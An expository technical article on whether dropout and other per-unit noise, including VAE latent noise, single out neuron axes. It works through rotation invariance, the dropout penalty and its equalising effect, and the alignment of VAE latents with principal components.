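# Dropout and per-unit noise: do they give individual neurons a special role?

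## Why noise on single neurons can single out a basis

Dropout is a method for training neural networks that sets a new random selection of neurons to zero at each training step, so the rest of the network has to produce its answer without them. Hinton and colleagues introduced it in 2012. *Dropout* (Arora, Bartlett and colleagues, 2020) describes its aim as breaking up "co-adaptation", in which a few neurons dominate what the network computes. AlexNet, the image classifier that won the 2012 ImageNet competition by a wide margin, used dropout.

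Dropout is one kind of per-unit noise, a random disturbance drawn independently for each neuron. Biological neurons have this kind of noise too, and their firing varies more when they fire faster. Qian, Liang and Fiete (2025) copied that pattern into artificial networks in *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*.

Trained networks would be easier to study if each neuron had a single meaning. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes an ideal image classifier in which one neuron responds only to the colour red, another only to a left-facing curve, and another only to a dog's snout. Some neurons in real networks do behave like this, but many do not, and in large language models such neurons appear to be rare. There is also a mathematical reason not to expect single neurons to be meaningful. A layer can often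 hold the same information along any rotated set of directions, which makes the neurons an arbitrary choice of axes. Noise applied to each neuron separately may remove this freedom. If so, it could help explain why information is sometimes concentrated in single neurons and sometimes spread across many.

### Rotating a layer

The activations of a layer with n neurons form a vector h = (h₁, …, hₙ), in which each neuron, or unit, corresponds to one coordinate. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as whether a picture contains a dog. Researchers usually model a feature as a direction in the space of activations, so that h is the sum of the directions of the features present, each multiplied by the strength of its feature.

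Suppose the layer is linear, so that it computes h = Wx from its input x, and the next layer computes y = Uh. Now take any rotation R, a matrix with RᵀR = I, which keeps all lengths and angles as they were. Replace W by RW and U by URᵀ. The layer now holds Rh in place of h, and the next layer computes

URᵀRh = Uh.

The output is unchanged for every input, although nearly every neuron now has a different activation. This property, called rotation invariance, means the loss stays the same when the activation space rotates and the adjoining weights rotate to match.

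If only the output mattered, R could be any invertible matrix, with its inverse absorbed into the next layer's weights. Elhage and colleagues make this point for word embeddings. Unlike most invertible matrices, rotations also preserve the sum of squared weights, which training often penalises, and one common kind of noise.

In a rotation-invariant layer, there is no reason to expect a feature to align with a single neuron. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, estimate that a feature in an arbitrary direction contributes about 1/√d of its size to each of d coordinates, or about 3 per cent in the language model they studied, where d = 1,280. They also rotated a trained model's residual stream, the vector that every layer of a transformer reads from and writes to. To do this, they removed a small dependence on the axes from the model's normalisation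 step and multiplied every matrix that reads from or writes to the stream by a random rotation or its transpose. The test loss, originally about 3.02 nats, changed by far less than the difference between two training runs with different random seeds.

Training may still favor particular axes even when the trained function is invariant to the choice of axes. In the same kind of model, certain coordinates held extreme values, which an arbitrary choice of axes would not produce. The three researchers suspected that the Adam optimizer was responsible. Noise during training is another possible cause.

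### Privileged axes and aligned features

A basis is a set of axes for the activation space. Elhage and colleagues call a basis privileged when something about the network makes its axes special. The neuron axes are privileged if the architecture or training procedure treats them differently from rotated axes.

A network can single out a basis even without noise. Most networks apply a nonlinear function to each neuron separately. The most common is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. ReLU turns the vector (1, −1) into (1, 0). If (1, −1) is first rotated by 45 degrees, it becomes (√2, 0), which ReLU does not change, and rotating back gives (1, −1) again. Rotating before ReLU therefore has a different effect from rotating after it, so the next layer's weights can no longer undo the rotation.

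*On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (Godfrey, Brown and colleagues, 2022) identifies, for different nonlinearities, the invertible linear maps that have the same effect when applied before the nonlinearity as some invertible linear map applied after it. With no nonlinearity, every invertible linear map qualifies. With a sigmoid, only permutations of the neurons do. With ReLU, the qualifying maps are permutations combined with a positive rescaling of each neuron. The ReLU maps are exactly the invertible linear maps that send every positive neuron axis to a positive neuron axis, so ReLU's symmetries alone determine the axes.

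They tested this on a small image network trained on CIFAR-10. They transformed one layer, froze everything up to that point and retrained the later layers for 50 epochs. The network lost much less accuracy after a random permutation with rescaling than after a random rotation.

In *The Spotlight Resonance Method*, Bird (2025) trained autoencoders, networks that compress an image and reconstruct it, with activation functions that act along directions other than the neuron axes. He kept the optimizer, the starting weights and the rest of the set-up as free of preferred axes as he could. After training, the activations clustered around the activation function's directions, not the neuron axes. The clustering was uneven, and many of those directions had almost no activations near them, but it is good evidence that neurons get their special role from whatever operation acts on them separately.

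The loss function can also single out a basis. *Matryoshka* training applies the loss to shortened versions of a representation that keep only its first few coordinates. *Objective-Specific Privileged Bases via Full-Prefix Matryoshka Learning* (2026) analyses how this breaks the rotational symmetry and distinguishes each coordinate from the others.

Features are axis-aligned when they lie along single neurons. A privileged neuron basis makes it worth asking whether they do, but Elhage and colleagues note that it "doesn't guarantee that features will be basis-aligned". Godfrey and colleagues tested this by joining the early layers of one trained network to the later layers of another through a connecting layer that could only permute and rescale neurons. At most layers, accuracy fell by less than about 10 per cent, which is surprisingly little, but a connecting layer that could also mix neurons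 did clearly better. If the same features lay along single neurons in both networks, mixing should have helped little.

When features do not lie along neurons, a single neuron can respond to several unrelated features, which makes it hard to interpret. Such a neuron is called polysemantic. One possible cause is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has neurons by using directions that are not orthogonal. Rotation alone can also make neurons polysemantic, so polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li et al., 2026) gives an example in which two features, each on its own neuron, are rotated by 45 degrees. Both neurons then respond to both features, although the two directions are still orthogonal and no information is lost.

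A spread-out code also doesn't have to be redundant. In a redundant code, the same information can be read from several neurons, so losing some of them does little harm. The rotated code of Shi and colleagues is not redundant, because removing one neuron leaves a single number, which is not enough to recover two features. If the two neurons instead carried only one feature, shared between them, either neuron would be enough to recover it.

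### Which noise has preferred axes

Nothing in the linear layer itself singles out the neuron axes. If we add noise η to its activations h, the next layer receives h + η. The noise preserves the rotational symmetry if rotating the noisy activations gives the same distribution as rotating the clean activations and then adding the noise. When the noise does not depend on h, this means it must be isotropic, so that Rη has the same distribution as η for every rotation R.

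Noise can be drawn separately for each neuron without singling out a basis. If each neuron receives independent Gaussian noise with mean zero and the same variance, the noise has the same distribution in every direction, so the axes used to generate it cannot be recovered from samples.

The Gaussian is also the only exception. John Herschel proved in 1850, and James Clerk Maxwell again in 1860, that if the components of a random vector are independent and its distribution is the same after every rotation, the components are Gaussian with mean zero and equal variance. The proof is short when the noise has a smooth density. Suppose the noise on two neurons has densities f and g. Independence makes the joint density f(a)g(b), and rotational symmetry makes it a function of a² + b² alone. Taking logarithms then shows that a function of a² plus a function of b² equals a function of their sum. This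 requires all three functions to be straight lines with the same slope, so log f(a) = c − ka² for some constants c and k. That makes f Gaussian, and g is Gaussian with the same k.

Maxwell derived the result for the velocities of colliding gas particles by assuming that the velocity components are independent, which Gyenis (2017) calls suspect in *Maxwell and the normal distribution*. Per-unit noise in a network is independent across units by construction. Whether it singles out a basis therefore depends on whether it departs from an equal-variance Gaussian and whether the loss is sensitive to the departure.

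Suppose each neuron independently receives noise of +σ or −σ with equal probability. With two neurons, the noise falls on the corners of a square, which has preferred axes. Yet its covariance matrix, the table of variances and covariances across neurons, is σ² times the identity, the same as for isotropic Gaussian noise. With a linear readout and squared error, mean-zero noise affects the average loss only through this matrix, so the square shape makes no difference. It could matter only with a nonlinear readout or another kind of loss.

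Dropout departs from the Gaussian in a way that even a linear readout registers. In its usual form, dropout at rate p sets each neuron to zero with probability p and divides the survivors by 1 − p. The division keeps the average activation at hᵢ, and therefore also the average input to the next layer, as *Dropout Universality* (2026) notes of the same convention. Seen as noise added to hᵢ, dropout contributes −hᵢ with probability p and hᵢ·p/(1 − p) with probability 1 − p. The variance is

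p·hᵢ² + (1 − p)·hᵢ²·p²/(1 − p)² = hᵢ²·p/(1 − p).

Different neurons have independent masks, so the covariance matrix of dropout noise is diagonal. Its i-th diagonal entry is p/(1 − p) · hᵢ².

This matrix does not rotate along with h. If h = (1, 0) and p = 0.5, dropout yields (0, 0) or (2, 0), so all the noise lies along the first neuron, with variance 1. Rotating the code by 45 degrees makes the clean vector (0.71, 0.71). Dropout can then produce four different points, and its noise has variance 0.5 in every direction. The total variance over the two neurons is 1 in both cases, but all of it falls along the feature before the rotation and only half of it does after.

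Rescaling neurons before a dropout mask gives the same result as rescaling them after it. The same is true of permuting them, if the mask is reordered to match, and no other linear map has this property for every mask. Godfrey and colleagues found the same symmetries for ReLU, except that dropout also allows changes of sign. Dropout on a purely linear layer therefore picks out the same axes as ReLU. Equal-variance Gaussian noise removes the freedom to rescale, because the noise is smaller relative to larger activations, but it still allows every rotation.

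### The cost of noise at the readout

How much does the noise hurt? Let the variance on neuron i be σ²|hᵢ|^α, the family that Qian and colleagues use, where σ sets the overall strength and α sets how fast the noise grows with activity. Let uᵢ be the outgoing weights of neuron i, that is, the i-th column of U, and let t be the target output. The squared error with noise is ‖t − Uh − Uη‖². Average over the noise. The cross term between t − Uh and Uη vanishes because the noise has mean zero, which leaves the error of the clean network plus the average of ‖Uη‖². Products of noise on different neurons average to zero as well, and so

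average extra squared error = σ² Σᵢ ‖uᵢ‖² |hᵢ|^α.

Each neuron adds a term equal to the squared size of its outgoing weights times a power of its activity. Three values of α cover most cases in the literature.

With α = 0, the noise is additive and does not depend on activity. The extra error is σ² times the sum of all squared outgoing weights, so training with this noise amounts to ordinary weight decay on U. Replacing U by URᵀ does not change that sum, because the noise has no preferred axes that affect squared error.

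With α = 1, the variance grows in proportion to activity, as in a Poisson process, the standard simple model of nerve firing. With α = 2, it grows with the square of activity, which makes the noise multiplicative. Dropout is an example of this second case, with σ² = p/(1 − p). In both cases the sum depends on each neuron's activity separately, so a rotation generally changes the sum.

For a network with one hidden layer and squared error, Arora and colleagues show that the dropout objective exactly equals the plain loss plus the same expression, averaged over the training data. This holds even if the hidden neurons are ReLUs, because only the step after the noise has to be linear. *Explicit Dropout* (2026) builds on this formula to replace the random masks in transformers with a fixed penalty. Deeper networks are harder to analyze because noise from one layer passes through the nonlinearities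 of the next. Qian and colleagues approximate the effect by adding up the error that each layer causes in the layer directly after it.

They also treat dropout without the division by 1 − p. The average squared disturbance is then p·hᵢ² instead of hᵢ²·p/(1 − p). At their dropout rate of 0.05 the two are nearly equal, while at p = 0.5 they differ by a factor of two. Either way, the average squared disturbance grows with the square of the activity, but omitting the division also shrinks the average activation, which the formula above does not cover.

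### One neuron or four

Two networks can represent the same feature, of strength 1, in different ways. In the first, the feature sits on a single neuron, with activations h = (1, 0, 0, 0) and readout weights (1, 0, 0, 0). In the second, it is spread equally over four neurons, with h = (½, ½, ½, ½) and readout weights (½, ½, ½, ½). A rotation turns the first network's activations and weights into the second's, and without noise both readouts return exactly 1.

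| | Feature on one neuron | Feature on four neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Readout variance, additive noise (α = 0) | σ² | σ² |
| Readout variance, Poisson-like noise (α = 1) | σ² | σ²/2 |
| Readout variance, multiplicative noise (α = 2) | σ² | σ²/4 |
| Readout variance, dropout at p = 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Chance that every carrying neuron survives dropout at p = 0.5 | 50% | 6.25% |

The two codes are equally good under additive noise, but under dropout the spread code's readout has a quarter of the variance. The single neuron gives a readout of 0 or 2 with equal probability, while the four neurons give 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5 or 2, with the middle values most likely.

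The advantage holds generally for a feature that shares its neurons with no other feature. Neuron i contributes uᵢhᵢ to the readout, these contributions must add up to 1, and the dropout error is proportional to the sum of their squares. With k neurons, that sum has a minimum of 1/k, reached when all contributions are equal. Arora and colleagues use a similar inequality to argue that dropout favours networks whose hidden neurons contribute about equally.

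In the last row of the table, the code on one neuron does better. If a later part of the network needs the complete pattern, as a logical AND needs all its inputs, a code on one neuron works half of the time and a code on four neurons works one time in sixteen. Under the same noise, the better code therefore depends on whether the goal is a small average error, which favors spreading the code over several neurons, or a high chance of no damage at all, which favors using one.

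The advantage of the spread code also depends on the other three neurons being otherwise unused. Suppose two features each have their own neuron, and only the first is active, with strength 1. At p = 0.5 the readout variance is 1 for the active feature and 0 for the silent one. Rotating the code by 45 degrees gives both readouts a variance of 0.5, so half the noise has moved from the first feature to the second and the total is unchanged. The same holds for any number of features when they fill the layer at right angles and the readout matches them. Every neuron's outgoing weight vector then has length 1, so the total squared error from dropout is p/(1 − p) times the squared length of h, which rotation doesn't change. The noise in such a layer still has preferred axes, but the total squared error is the same for aligned and spread features.

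Whether features align with neurons or spread across them must therefore also depend on the number of features relative to neurons, the nonlinearity and what the loss measures. Trained networks have shown both outcomes. *On the Implicit Bias of Dropout* (2018) shows that in linear networks with one hidden layer, dropout tends to spread features by making the weights of all hidden neurons equally large. Qian and colleagues trained nonlinear networks on four unrelated inputs with α = 1 and α = 2 noise, and the neurons formed four separate groups, one for each input.

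## Dropout in linear networks spreads features evenly

In a linear network with one hidden layer, the architecture does not single out the neurons, so any preference for particular axes has to come from the noise. *On the Implicit Bias of Dropout*, by Mianjy, Arora and Vidal, solves this case exactly. Dropout favours rotations that give every neuron the same weight, and these often mix several features in each neuron.

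### A penalty on fourth powers

The simplest version is an autoencoder with tied weights, which encodes and decodes the input with the same weight matrix U. The r hidden units compute h = Uᵀx, and the output is Uh = UUᵀx, so column uᵢ of U holds both the incoming and the outgoing weights of unit i. The inputs are white, meaning that their coordinates are uncorrelated and each has variance 1. The target is Mx for some fixed matrix M. In an ordinary autoencoder M is the identity, while a general M lets some directions of the input matter more than others. The average squared error is then ‖M − UUᵀ‖², the sum of the squared entries of M − UUᵀ.

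As in any linear layer, a rotation Q of the hidden units leaves the error unchanged, here because UQQᵀUᵀ = UUᵀ.

Dropout adds a cost that does change. By the readout-error formula, unit i contributes p/(1 − p) times the squared length of its outgoing weights times its mean squared activity. The activity is uᵢ·x, and for white inputs its mean square is ‖uᵢ‖², the same number again. The full objective is therefore

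‖M − UUᵀ‖² + λ Σᵢ ‖uᵢ‖⁴, with λ = p/(1 − p).

Dropout penalises the sum of ‖uᵢ‖⁴. Rotations can change this sum, although they preserve the sum of the squared norms ‖uᵢ‖². For a fixed sum of squared norms, the penalty is smallest when all the norms are equal.

If the incoming weights vᵢ can differ from the outgoing weights uᵢ, the network computes UVᵀx and the penalty becomes λ Σᵢ ‖uᵢ‖²‖vᵢ‖². Doubling a unit's incoming weights and halving its outgoing weights changes neither the output nor the penalty, which depends only on each unit's product ‖uᵢ‖‖vᵢ‖. Cavazza, Morerio and colleagues (2017) had already derived this penalty for approximating a given matrix by a product of two thinner ones, in *Dropout as a Low-Rank Regularizer for Matrix Factorization*.

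### Why unequal units are never optimal

Suppose the tied autoencoder has two units with different norms, ‖u₁‖ > ‖u₂‖. Mianjy, Arora and Vidal rotate these two units by a small angle φ and leave the others alone. The new squared norm of the first unit is

cos²φ ‖u₁‖² + sin²φ ‖u₂‖² + 2 sin φ cos φ (u₁·u₂).

We can choose the sign of φ so that the last term is not positive. The first unit's squared norm then falls, and the second unit's rises by the same amount because the total is fixed. If the angle is small enough, the two squared norms move closer together, so the sum of the fourth powers of the norms decreases while the error stays the same.

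The angle can be as small as we like, so any network with unequal norms has a better network arbitrarily close to it and cannot be a local optimum. The argument holds for any positive λ, so all local optima have equal norms at any dropout rate above zero. This result is the paper's Lemma 4.1.

Two neurons with orthogonal weight vectors u₁ = (3, 0) and u₂ = (0, 1) have squared norms 9 and 1, so the sum of the fourth powers of their norms is 81 + 1 = 82. Mixing them with a 45-degree rotation gives (2.12, 0.71) and (−2.12, 0.71). Both squared norms are now 5, and the sum falls to 25 + 25 = 50. For a rotation by an angle φ between 0 and 45 degrees, the sum is 50 + 32 cos²(2φ), so even 10 degrees lowers it to about 78. The matrix UUᵀ keeps the entries 9 and 1 on its diagonal at every angle, and the network computes the same function, but each neuron now responds to both input directions instead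 of one.

The aligned code in this example has the highest penalty of any rotation. The sum of fourth powers plus the squared overlaps (uᵢ·uⱼ)² of all ordered pairs of different units equals the sum of squared entries of UᵀU, which no rotation can change. A lower penalty therefore always means more overlap between units. In the example, the overlap goes from 0 to −4, and counting its square once in each order gives 32, which is the drop in penalty from 82 to 50. When features are orthogonal and each has its own neuron, the units have no overlap, so the penalty is at its maximum.

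Mianjy, Arora and Vidal show that if the gradient vanishes at a network with unequal norms, the objective curves downward in at least one direction. The network is therefore at a saddle point, which gradient descent can generally escape.

The lemma covers only tied weights. For separate incoming and outgoing weights, the three researchers prove that the products ‖uᵢ‖‖vᵢ‖ are equal at every global optimum, but they do not extend the proof to local optima. Rotation alone cannot always equalize the products for a given pair of weight matrices, but there is always another pair that computes the same function and whose products a rotation can equalize.

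### The best network

The global optimum determines both the function the network computes and how that computation is divided among its neurons. The function depends on the singular values of M, which measure how strongly M acts along each of a set of orthogonal directions. Once the norms are equal, the penalty is λ/r times the square of the sum of the network's own singular values. That sum is called the nuclear norm, and because it is convex, it is a standard substitute for matrix rank in optimization problems.

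Let σᵢ be the singular values of M and sᵢ those of the network. The network has to minimise

Σᵢ (σᵢ − sᵢ)² + (λ/r)(Σᵢ sᵢ)².

Setting the derivative to zero gives σᵢ − sᵢ = (λ/r) Σⱼ sⱼ for every direction with sᵢ > 0. The right-hand side is the same for each direction, so dropout subtracts the same amount from every singular value and sets any that would become negative to zero. If ρ singular values stay positive, that amount is λ(σ₁ + … + σ_ρ)/(r + λρ). Dropout therefore favours low-rank solutions, which use fewer independent directions than the layer could hold.

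The second part is a rotation that makes the norms equal. Such a rotation always exists, and it can be built one unit at a time. The first new axis points along the sum of the eigenvectors of UᵀU, and the unit on this axis has exactly the average squared norm. The same step then works on the remaining r − 1 dimensions, and so on to the last unit.

For a target with singular values 9 and 1, the formula gives these optimal networks:

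| Hidden units | Dropout rate | Strong direction | Weak direction | Squared norm of each unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.1 | 8.5 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| 20 | 0.5 | 8.55 | 0.55 | 0.45 |

With two units and a dropout rate of 0.1, the network keeps both directions and each neuron mixes them. At rates of 0.2 and above, the network loses the weak direction and both neurons carry only the strong one. The code is then redundant, and neither neuron is mixed because only one of the two features remains.

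The last row shows that width weakens the effect. The pressure towards low rank depends on λ/r, so twenty units at a rate of 0.5 keep the weak direction that two units lose. Cavazza and colleagues also noticed that duplicating every unit and dividing all weights by √2 halves the penalty without changing the product of the two matrices. With a fixed dropout rate and no limit on width, the penalty can therefore get as close to zero as we like. They kept the pressure constant by increasing λ in proportion to the number of units. Mianjy, Arora and Vidal instead keep both the rate and the width fixed, which is closer to how people use dropout.

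Squaring the nuclear norm does not change the form of the solution. *On the Regularization Landscape for the Linear Recommendation Models* (2026) shows that a penalty on any power of the nuclear norm, from the first upwards, subtracts the same amount from every singular value and sets any that would become negative to zero.

For tied weights, Mianjy, Arora and Vidal prove that every local optimum is global if λ is below the value at which the weakest of the r directions would vanish, so training has no worse local optima to get stuck in. In the two-unit example, that value is λ = 1/4, or a dropout rate of 0.2. They also trained networks with separate incoming and outgoing weights, using 80 inputs, 120 outputs and either 20 or 80 hidden units, at dropout rates from about 0.09 to 0.5. Over 50 runs, the objective approached its theoretical minimum, and the variance of ‖uᵢ‖‖vᵢ‖ across units fell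 towards zero, faster at higher rates.

Deeper linear networks behave similarly, but the theory has gaps. In *On Dropout and Nuclear Norm Regularization*, Mianjy and Arora (2019) show that the dropout penalty is at least a constant times the squared nuclear norm of the whole network's map, and that it reaches this bound only if the network is equalized in a suitable sense. They showed that an equalized network exists for every map of rank one, but left the general case open. In their experiments, a network with five hidden layers and a single output became nearly equalized early in training. Higher dropout rates removed more directions, as expected, but the remaining singular values did not all shrink by the same amount.

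All of these results are easiest to state for white inputs. Mianjy and Arora call this assumption "by no means restrictive", because the first layer's weights can absorb any correlations in the data. A year later, they and other colleagues called it a strong assumption. They were concerned with whether dropout limits overfitting. With white inputs, for example, dropout in a deep linear network with one output only scales the whole map down, which they considered of little use. The assumption matters less for the question of axes. With correlated inputs and separate incoming and outgoing weights, dropout makes the length of a unit's outgoing weight vector times its root-mean-square activity equal across units. The neurons still end up contributing equally, although their weight norms may differ.

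### Equal norms without interpretable neurons

Aligned and mixed codes can be equally good under dropout, unlike in the earlier two-unit example. Suppose the input consists of two independent features of variance 1, the network has two units, and the target is the input itself. Both singular values of M are 1, and dropout shrinks both to 1 − p. The optimal U is √(1 − p) times any rotation matrix, whether it aligns the units with the features or mixes them, because every column of U then has squared norm 1 − p.

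Here both features have strength 1, so the two neurons can have equal norms without mixing the features. In the earlier example, the strengths were 9 and 1, so the neurons had to mix the features to have equal norms.

A layer with more units has more ways to reach the minimum penalty. Suppose the trained network's singular values are 9 and 1 and it has ten units. Nine units could each have the weight vector (1, 0) and the tenth (0, 1). All ten norms then equal 1, the penalty is the minimum for this function, and every neuron responds to a single feature. But some rotations of this code also keep all norms equal while mixing the features in many of the neurons, and they have exactly the same penalty. If ten units carry ten features of different strengths, the layer can rotate through 45 independent angles, one for each pair of units. Requiring equal norms imposes only nine conditions on these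 angles, which in general leaves a 36-dimensional family of equally good codes.

Dropout gives a linear layer a privileged basis in a weak sense. It constrains the lengths of the neurons' weight vectors and rules out most rotations, but it does not determine what any neuron represents. Equal norms in a trained network would be good evidence that the neuron axes mattered during training, but they would not show whether individual neurons were interpretable.

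### What changes with a nonlinearity

The lemma relies on rotating two units to even out their contributions without changing the output, which a ReLU between the two layers generally prevents. Dropout still favors equal contributions. For white inputs distributed symmetrically around zero, Arora and colleagues show that the penalty is half the linear penalty, because a ReLU unit outputs zero for half of the inputs.

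A nonlinear network with spare hidden units can still spread a feature over several neurons by copying units, without mixing the feature with others. Replacing a unit with two copies, each with half its outgoing weights, leaves the output unchanged for any nonlinearity and halves the unit's share of the dropout penalty.

Arora and colleagues measured how evenly neurons contributed in ReLU networks trained to tell handwritten 4s from 7s. Their measure is 1 when all r hidden neurons contribute equally and falls to 1/√r when only one contributes. Higher dropout rates made the contributions more even, and the effect was weaker in wider layers, as the linear theory would predict. Training without dropout also evened out the contributions somewhat, so dropout strengthens an existing tendency.

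Zhang and Xu (2022), in *Implicit regularization of dropout*, studied what the neurons respond to, beginning with two ReLU units that together must match a single target unit on two data points. The units' contributions are vectors o₁ and o₂, with one entry per data point. Their sum must equal the target vector, and the dropout penalty is proportional to ‖o₁‖² + ‖o₂‖². Any part of o₁ perpendicular to the target must be cancelled by part of o₂, so it increases the penalty without improving the fit. At the minimum, both contributions are parallel to the target and the two units' incoming weights are also parallel, so the units are copies of each other up to scale.

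Larger networks showed the same pattern. Zhang and Xu trained networks of 1,000 units with a smooth nonlinearity (tanh) to fit a curve through a few points. They chose starting weights that ordinary training barely changes, and the units' incoming weights did stay close to them without dropout, but with dropout they gathered around a few directions. In ResNet-18, an image classifier, dropout also reduced the number of clearly distinct weight directions in the layers they examined.

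The penalty seems to cause the clustering. When a network trained without dropout was trained further with the explicit penalty instead of random masks, its weights clustered in the same way. Training on batches of two examples, which is also noisy, produced no significant clustering. That comparison is weaker evidence about the axes, because batch noise differs from dropout in many other respects. Adding equal-variance Gaussian noise to the same neurons would be a cleaner test.

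Clustering also does not always occur. Zhang and Xu note that it does not appear when the training set is a single data point. When neurons do cluster, many of them share a direction, but that direction could be a mixture of features.

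## Variational autoencoders with separate noise on each latent unit

Dropout disturbs every unit at the same rate, but training a variational autoencoder sets a separate amount of noise for each unit. In linear networks, these separate noise levels put directions of unequal importance on different units, whereas dropout mixes them.

A variational autoencoder, or VAE, has an encoder that compresses an input into a small layer of latent units and a decoder that reconstructs the input from them. For each input x, the encoder outputs a mean μⱼ and a variance σⱼ² for every latent unit j. The unit's activation is a random draw from a Gaussian with that mean and variance, independent of the draws for the other units. The decoder receives only these draws. Training minimises

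‖x − reconstruction‖² + β · ½ Σⱼ (μⱼ² + σⱼ² − log σⱼ² − 1).

The second term is a penalty that measures how far each unit's distribution is from a standard Gaussian, with mean 0 and variance 1. Its weight β is 1 in the original VAE and adjustable in a popular variant, the β-VAE. The penalty on a unit is zero only if its mean is 0 and its variance is 1 for every input, in which case the unit is pure noise. For a unit to carry information, its mean has to vary with the input and its noise has to be small enough for the decoder to recover the mean. Both increase the penalty. For example, lowering the variance to 0.01 adds about 1.8 to the unweighted penalty even if the mean stays at zero.

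The latent units of VAEs are often interpretable. In one β-VAE trained on photographs of faces, changing a single latent unit turns the head and changes little else in the picture. Researchers call a representation disentangled when each latent unit varies with one of the factors that generated the data, such as the position or colour of an object. Disentanglement is therefore a kind of axis alignment, and researchers can measure it on datasets they built themselves, because they know the factors.

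### Why the standard Gaussian does not choose the axes

The standard Gaussian is isotropic, so it can't be the source of a preference for particular axes. If we rotate the latent space by R and let the decoder undo the rotation, the reconstruction and the sum of the squared means don't change. But the rotation turns the noise's diagonal covariance matrix D, whose diagonal entries are the variances σⱼ², into RDRᵀ. This matrix usually has nonzero entries off the diagonal, so the noise on different units is now correlated.

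Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius (2018), in *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)*, prove that the VAE objective has the same value after any such rotation if the encoder can produce the rotated noise. A standard encoder can't, because it outputs one variance per unit and no correlations between units. They assume VAE designers made this choice for computational convenience, which explains the "by accident" in the title.

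If all the variances are equal, D is a multiple of the identity and RDRᵀ = D, so the noise is isotropic. Some axes are therefore special in a VAE only because its units can have different amounts of noise.

### Putting the noise where it does least harm

In a linear decoder, each latent unit j is multiplied by a column of weights cⱼ. By the readout-error formula, the noise adds Σⱼ ‖cⱼ‖² σⱼ² to the average squared error. The decoder is more sensitive to units with longer columns.

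When the variances are small, they affect the penalty almost entirely through −½ Σⱼ log σⱼ², so halving any unit's variance raises the penalty by the same amount. Rolínek and colleagues hold this sum fixed, which fixes the product of the variances, and ask how to divide the precision among the units. The added error is smallest when ‖cⱼ‖² σⱼ² is the same for every unit, so the units to which the decoder is most sensitive should have the least noise.

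Their example has two latent units with columns (4, −3, 5) and (1, 1, −1), whose squared lengths are 50 and 3. The best noise variances are in the ratio 3 to 50, and the added error is 2√(50 · 3) ≈ 24.5, times a constant that depends on the budget. After a 45-degree rotation of the latent space, the squared lengths are 30.5 and 22.5. The decoder is now sensitive to noise on both units, and the added error rises to 52.4 times the same constant.

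With the best variances, the added error depends on the product of the column lengths. Two columns span a parallelogram, and rotating the latent space changes its sides but not its area. For a given area, the product of the side lengths is smallest when the parallelogram is a rectangle, and the same holds in higher dimensions. The best rotation therefore makes the columns orthogonal. In the example, the columns are slightly off a right angle, and a further small rotation would reduce 24.5 to 23.2.

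Orthogonal columns of different lengths leave no freedom to rotate the latent units. In a linear VAE, the columns lie along the principal components of the data, which principal component analysis (PCA) finds by taking the direction of greatest variance, then the orthogonal direction of greatest remaining variance, and so on. *Don't Blame the ELBO! A Linear VAE Perspective on Posterior Collapse* (Lucas, Tucker and colleagues, 2019) proves this for the full VAE objective when the variances along the components are distinct. It also shows that restricting the noise to be independent creates no new local optima. The proof resembles the one for dropout. If the columns are not orthogonal, a tiny rotation of the latent units improves the objective without changing how well the decoder's model fits the data.

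For a nonlinear decoder, Rolínek and colleagues apply the argument separately around each data point, where the decoder is approximately linear. They assume that every latent unit is either precise or almost pure noise that the decoder ignores. On five datasets, the simplified penalty implied by this assumption stayed within 3 per cent of the true penalty for at least 90 per cent of training. They prove that the columns of the decoder's local linear approximation are orthogonal at every optimum of a simplified problem, in which the latent space may rotate independently at each data point. A real decoder has one set of weights for all data points, so the theorem shows a pressure towards orthogonality but doesn't guarantee that training will achieve it.

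Orthogonality is also a slightly weaker property than alignment. In *Demystifying Inductive Biases for β-VAE Based Architectures* (2021), the same three researchers called their earlier argument "technically incomplete" as a proof that linear VAEs perform PCA, and added a theorem on alignment for the linear case.

### The opposite of dropout

The weight vectors of the two neurons from the dropout example, (3, 0) and (0, 1), can also serve as the columns of a VAE decoder. For the Gaussian noise in the table, the product of the two variances is always 0.0001.

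| Squared error added by the noise | One feature per unit (squared lengths 9 and 1) | Features mixed at 45 degrees (5 and 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Dropout at p = 0.5 | 82 | 50 |
| Gaussian noise, both variances 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Gaussian noise, best variance for each unit | 0.06 | 0.10 |

Dropout favours the mixed code, equal Gaussian noise favours neither, and noise adjusted to each unit favours the aligned code. The dropout figures are on a different scale, so only comparisons within a row matter. The squared lengths have the same total in both codes. For a given total, equal lengths minimise the dropout penalty but maximise the product of the lengths, and the error from adjusted noise depends on that product.

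The difference comes from the ratio of noise to signal. Dropout at a fixed rate gives every unit the same ratio, so only spreading an important direction across units can protect it. A VAE can give an important direction its own precise unit and a less important direction a noisy one. Mixing the two directions across both units would require high precision on both.

Dropout can also separate directions if it treats units differently. In *Learning Ordered Representations with Nested Dropout*, Rippel, Gelbart and Adams (2014) number the latent units from 1 to K, draw a random cutoff b at each training step and drop every unit after b. Unit 5 is therefore present only when units 1 to 4 are too. The average loss is a weighted sum of the losses for codes of every length, much like the Matryoshka loss.

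In a linear autoencoder, the first b principal components are the best code of length b, for every b. PCA therefore minimises every term of the nested dropout loss. Rippel and colleagues prove that if every cutoff has a positive probability and the decoder's columns are orthogonal and of length 1, the only optimum is the top K principal components in order of variance. Without the constraint on the columns, some mixing and rescaling of the components is still possible.

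The fixed order makes the later units hard to train. In a network with 100 latent units, trained on small colour photographs, the chance of drawing a cutoff beyond the 50th unit was about 0.5 per cent. Rippel and colleagues addressed this by freezing each early unit once it had converged. The designer also has to choose in advance how important each unit will be. Cui, Mao and colleagues (2021) address this in *Variational Nested Dropout* by learning the drop rates.

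Nested dropout singles out individual units much more strongly than ordinary dropout does, because even swapping two units changes the loss. However, its masks are not independent across units, so it isn't per-unit noise in the sense used for dropout and VAEs.

### Experiments with correlated noise

If independent noise causes the alignment, allowing correlated noise should remove it. Rolínek and colleagues tested this by training a VAE whose encoder outputs a full covariance matrix for each input. They compared it with an ordinary VAE and a plain autoencoder, which has no latent noise.

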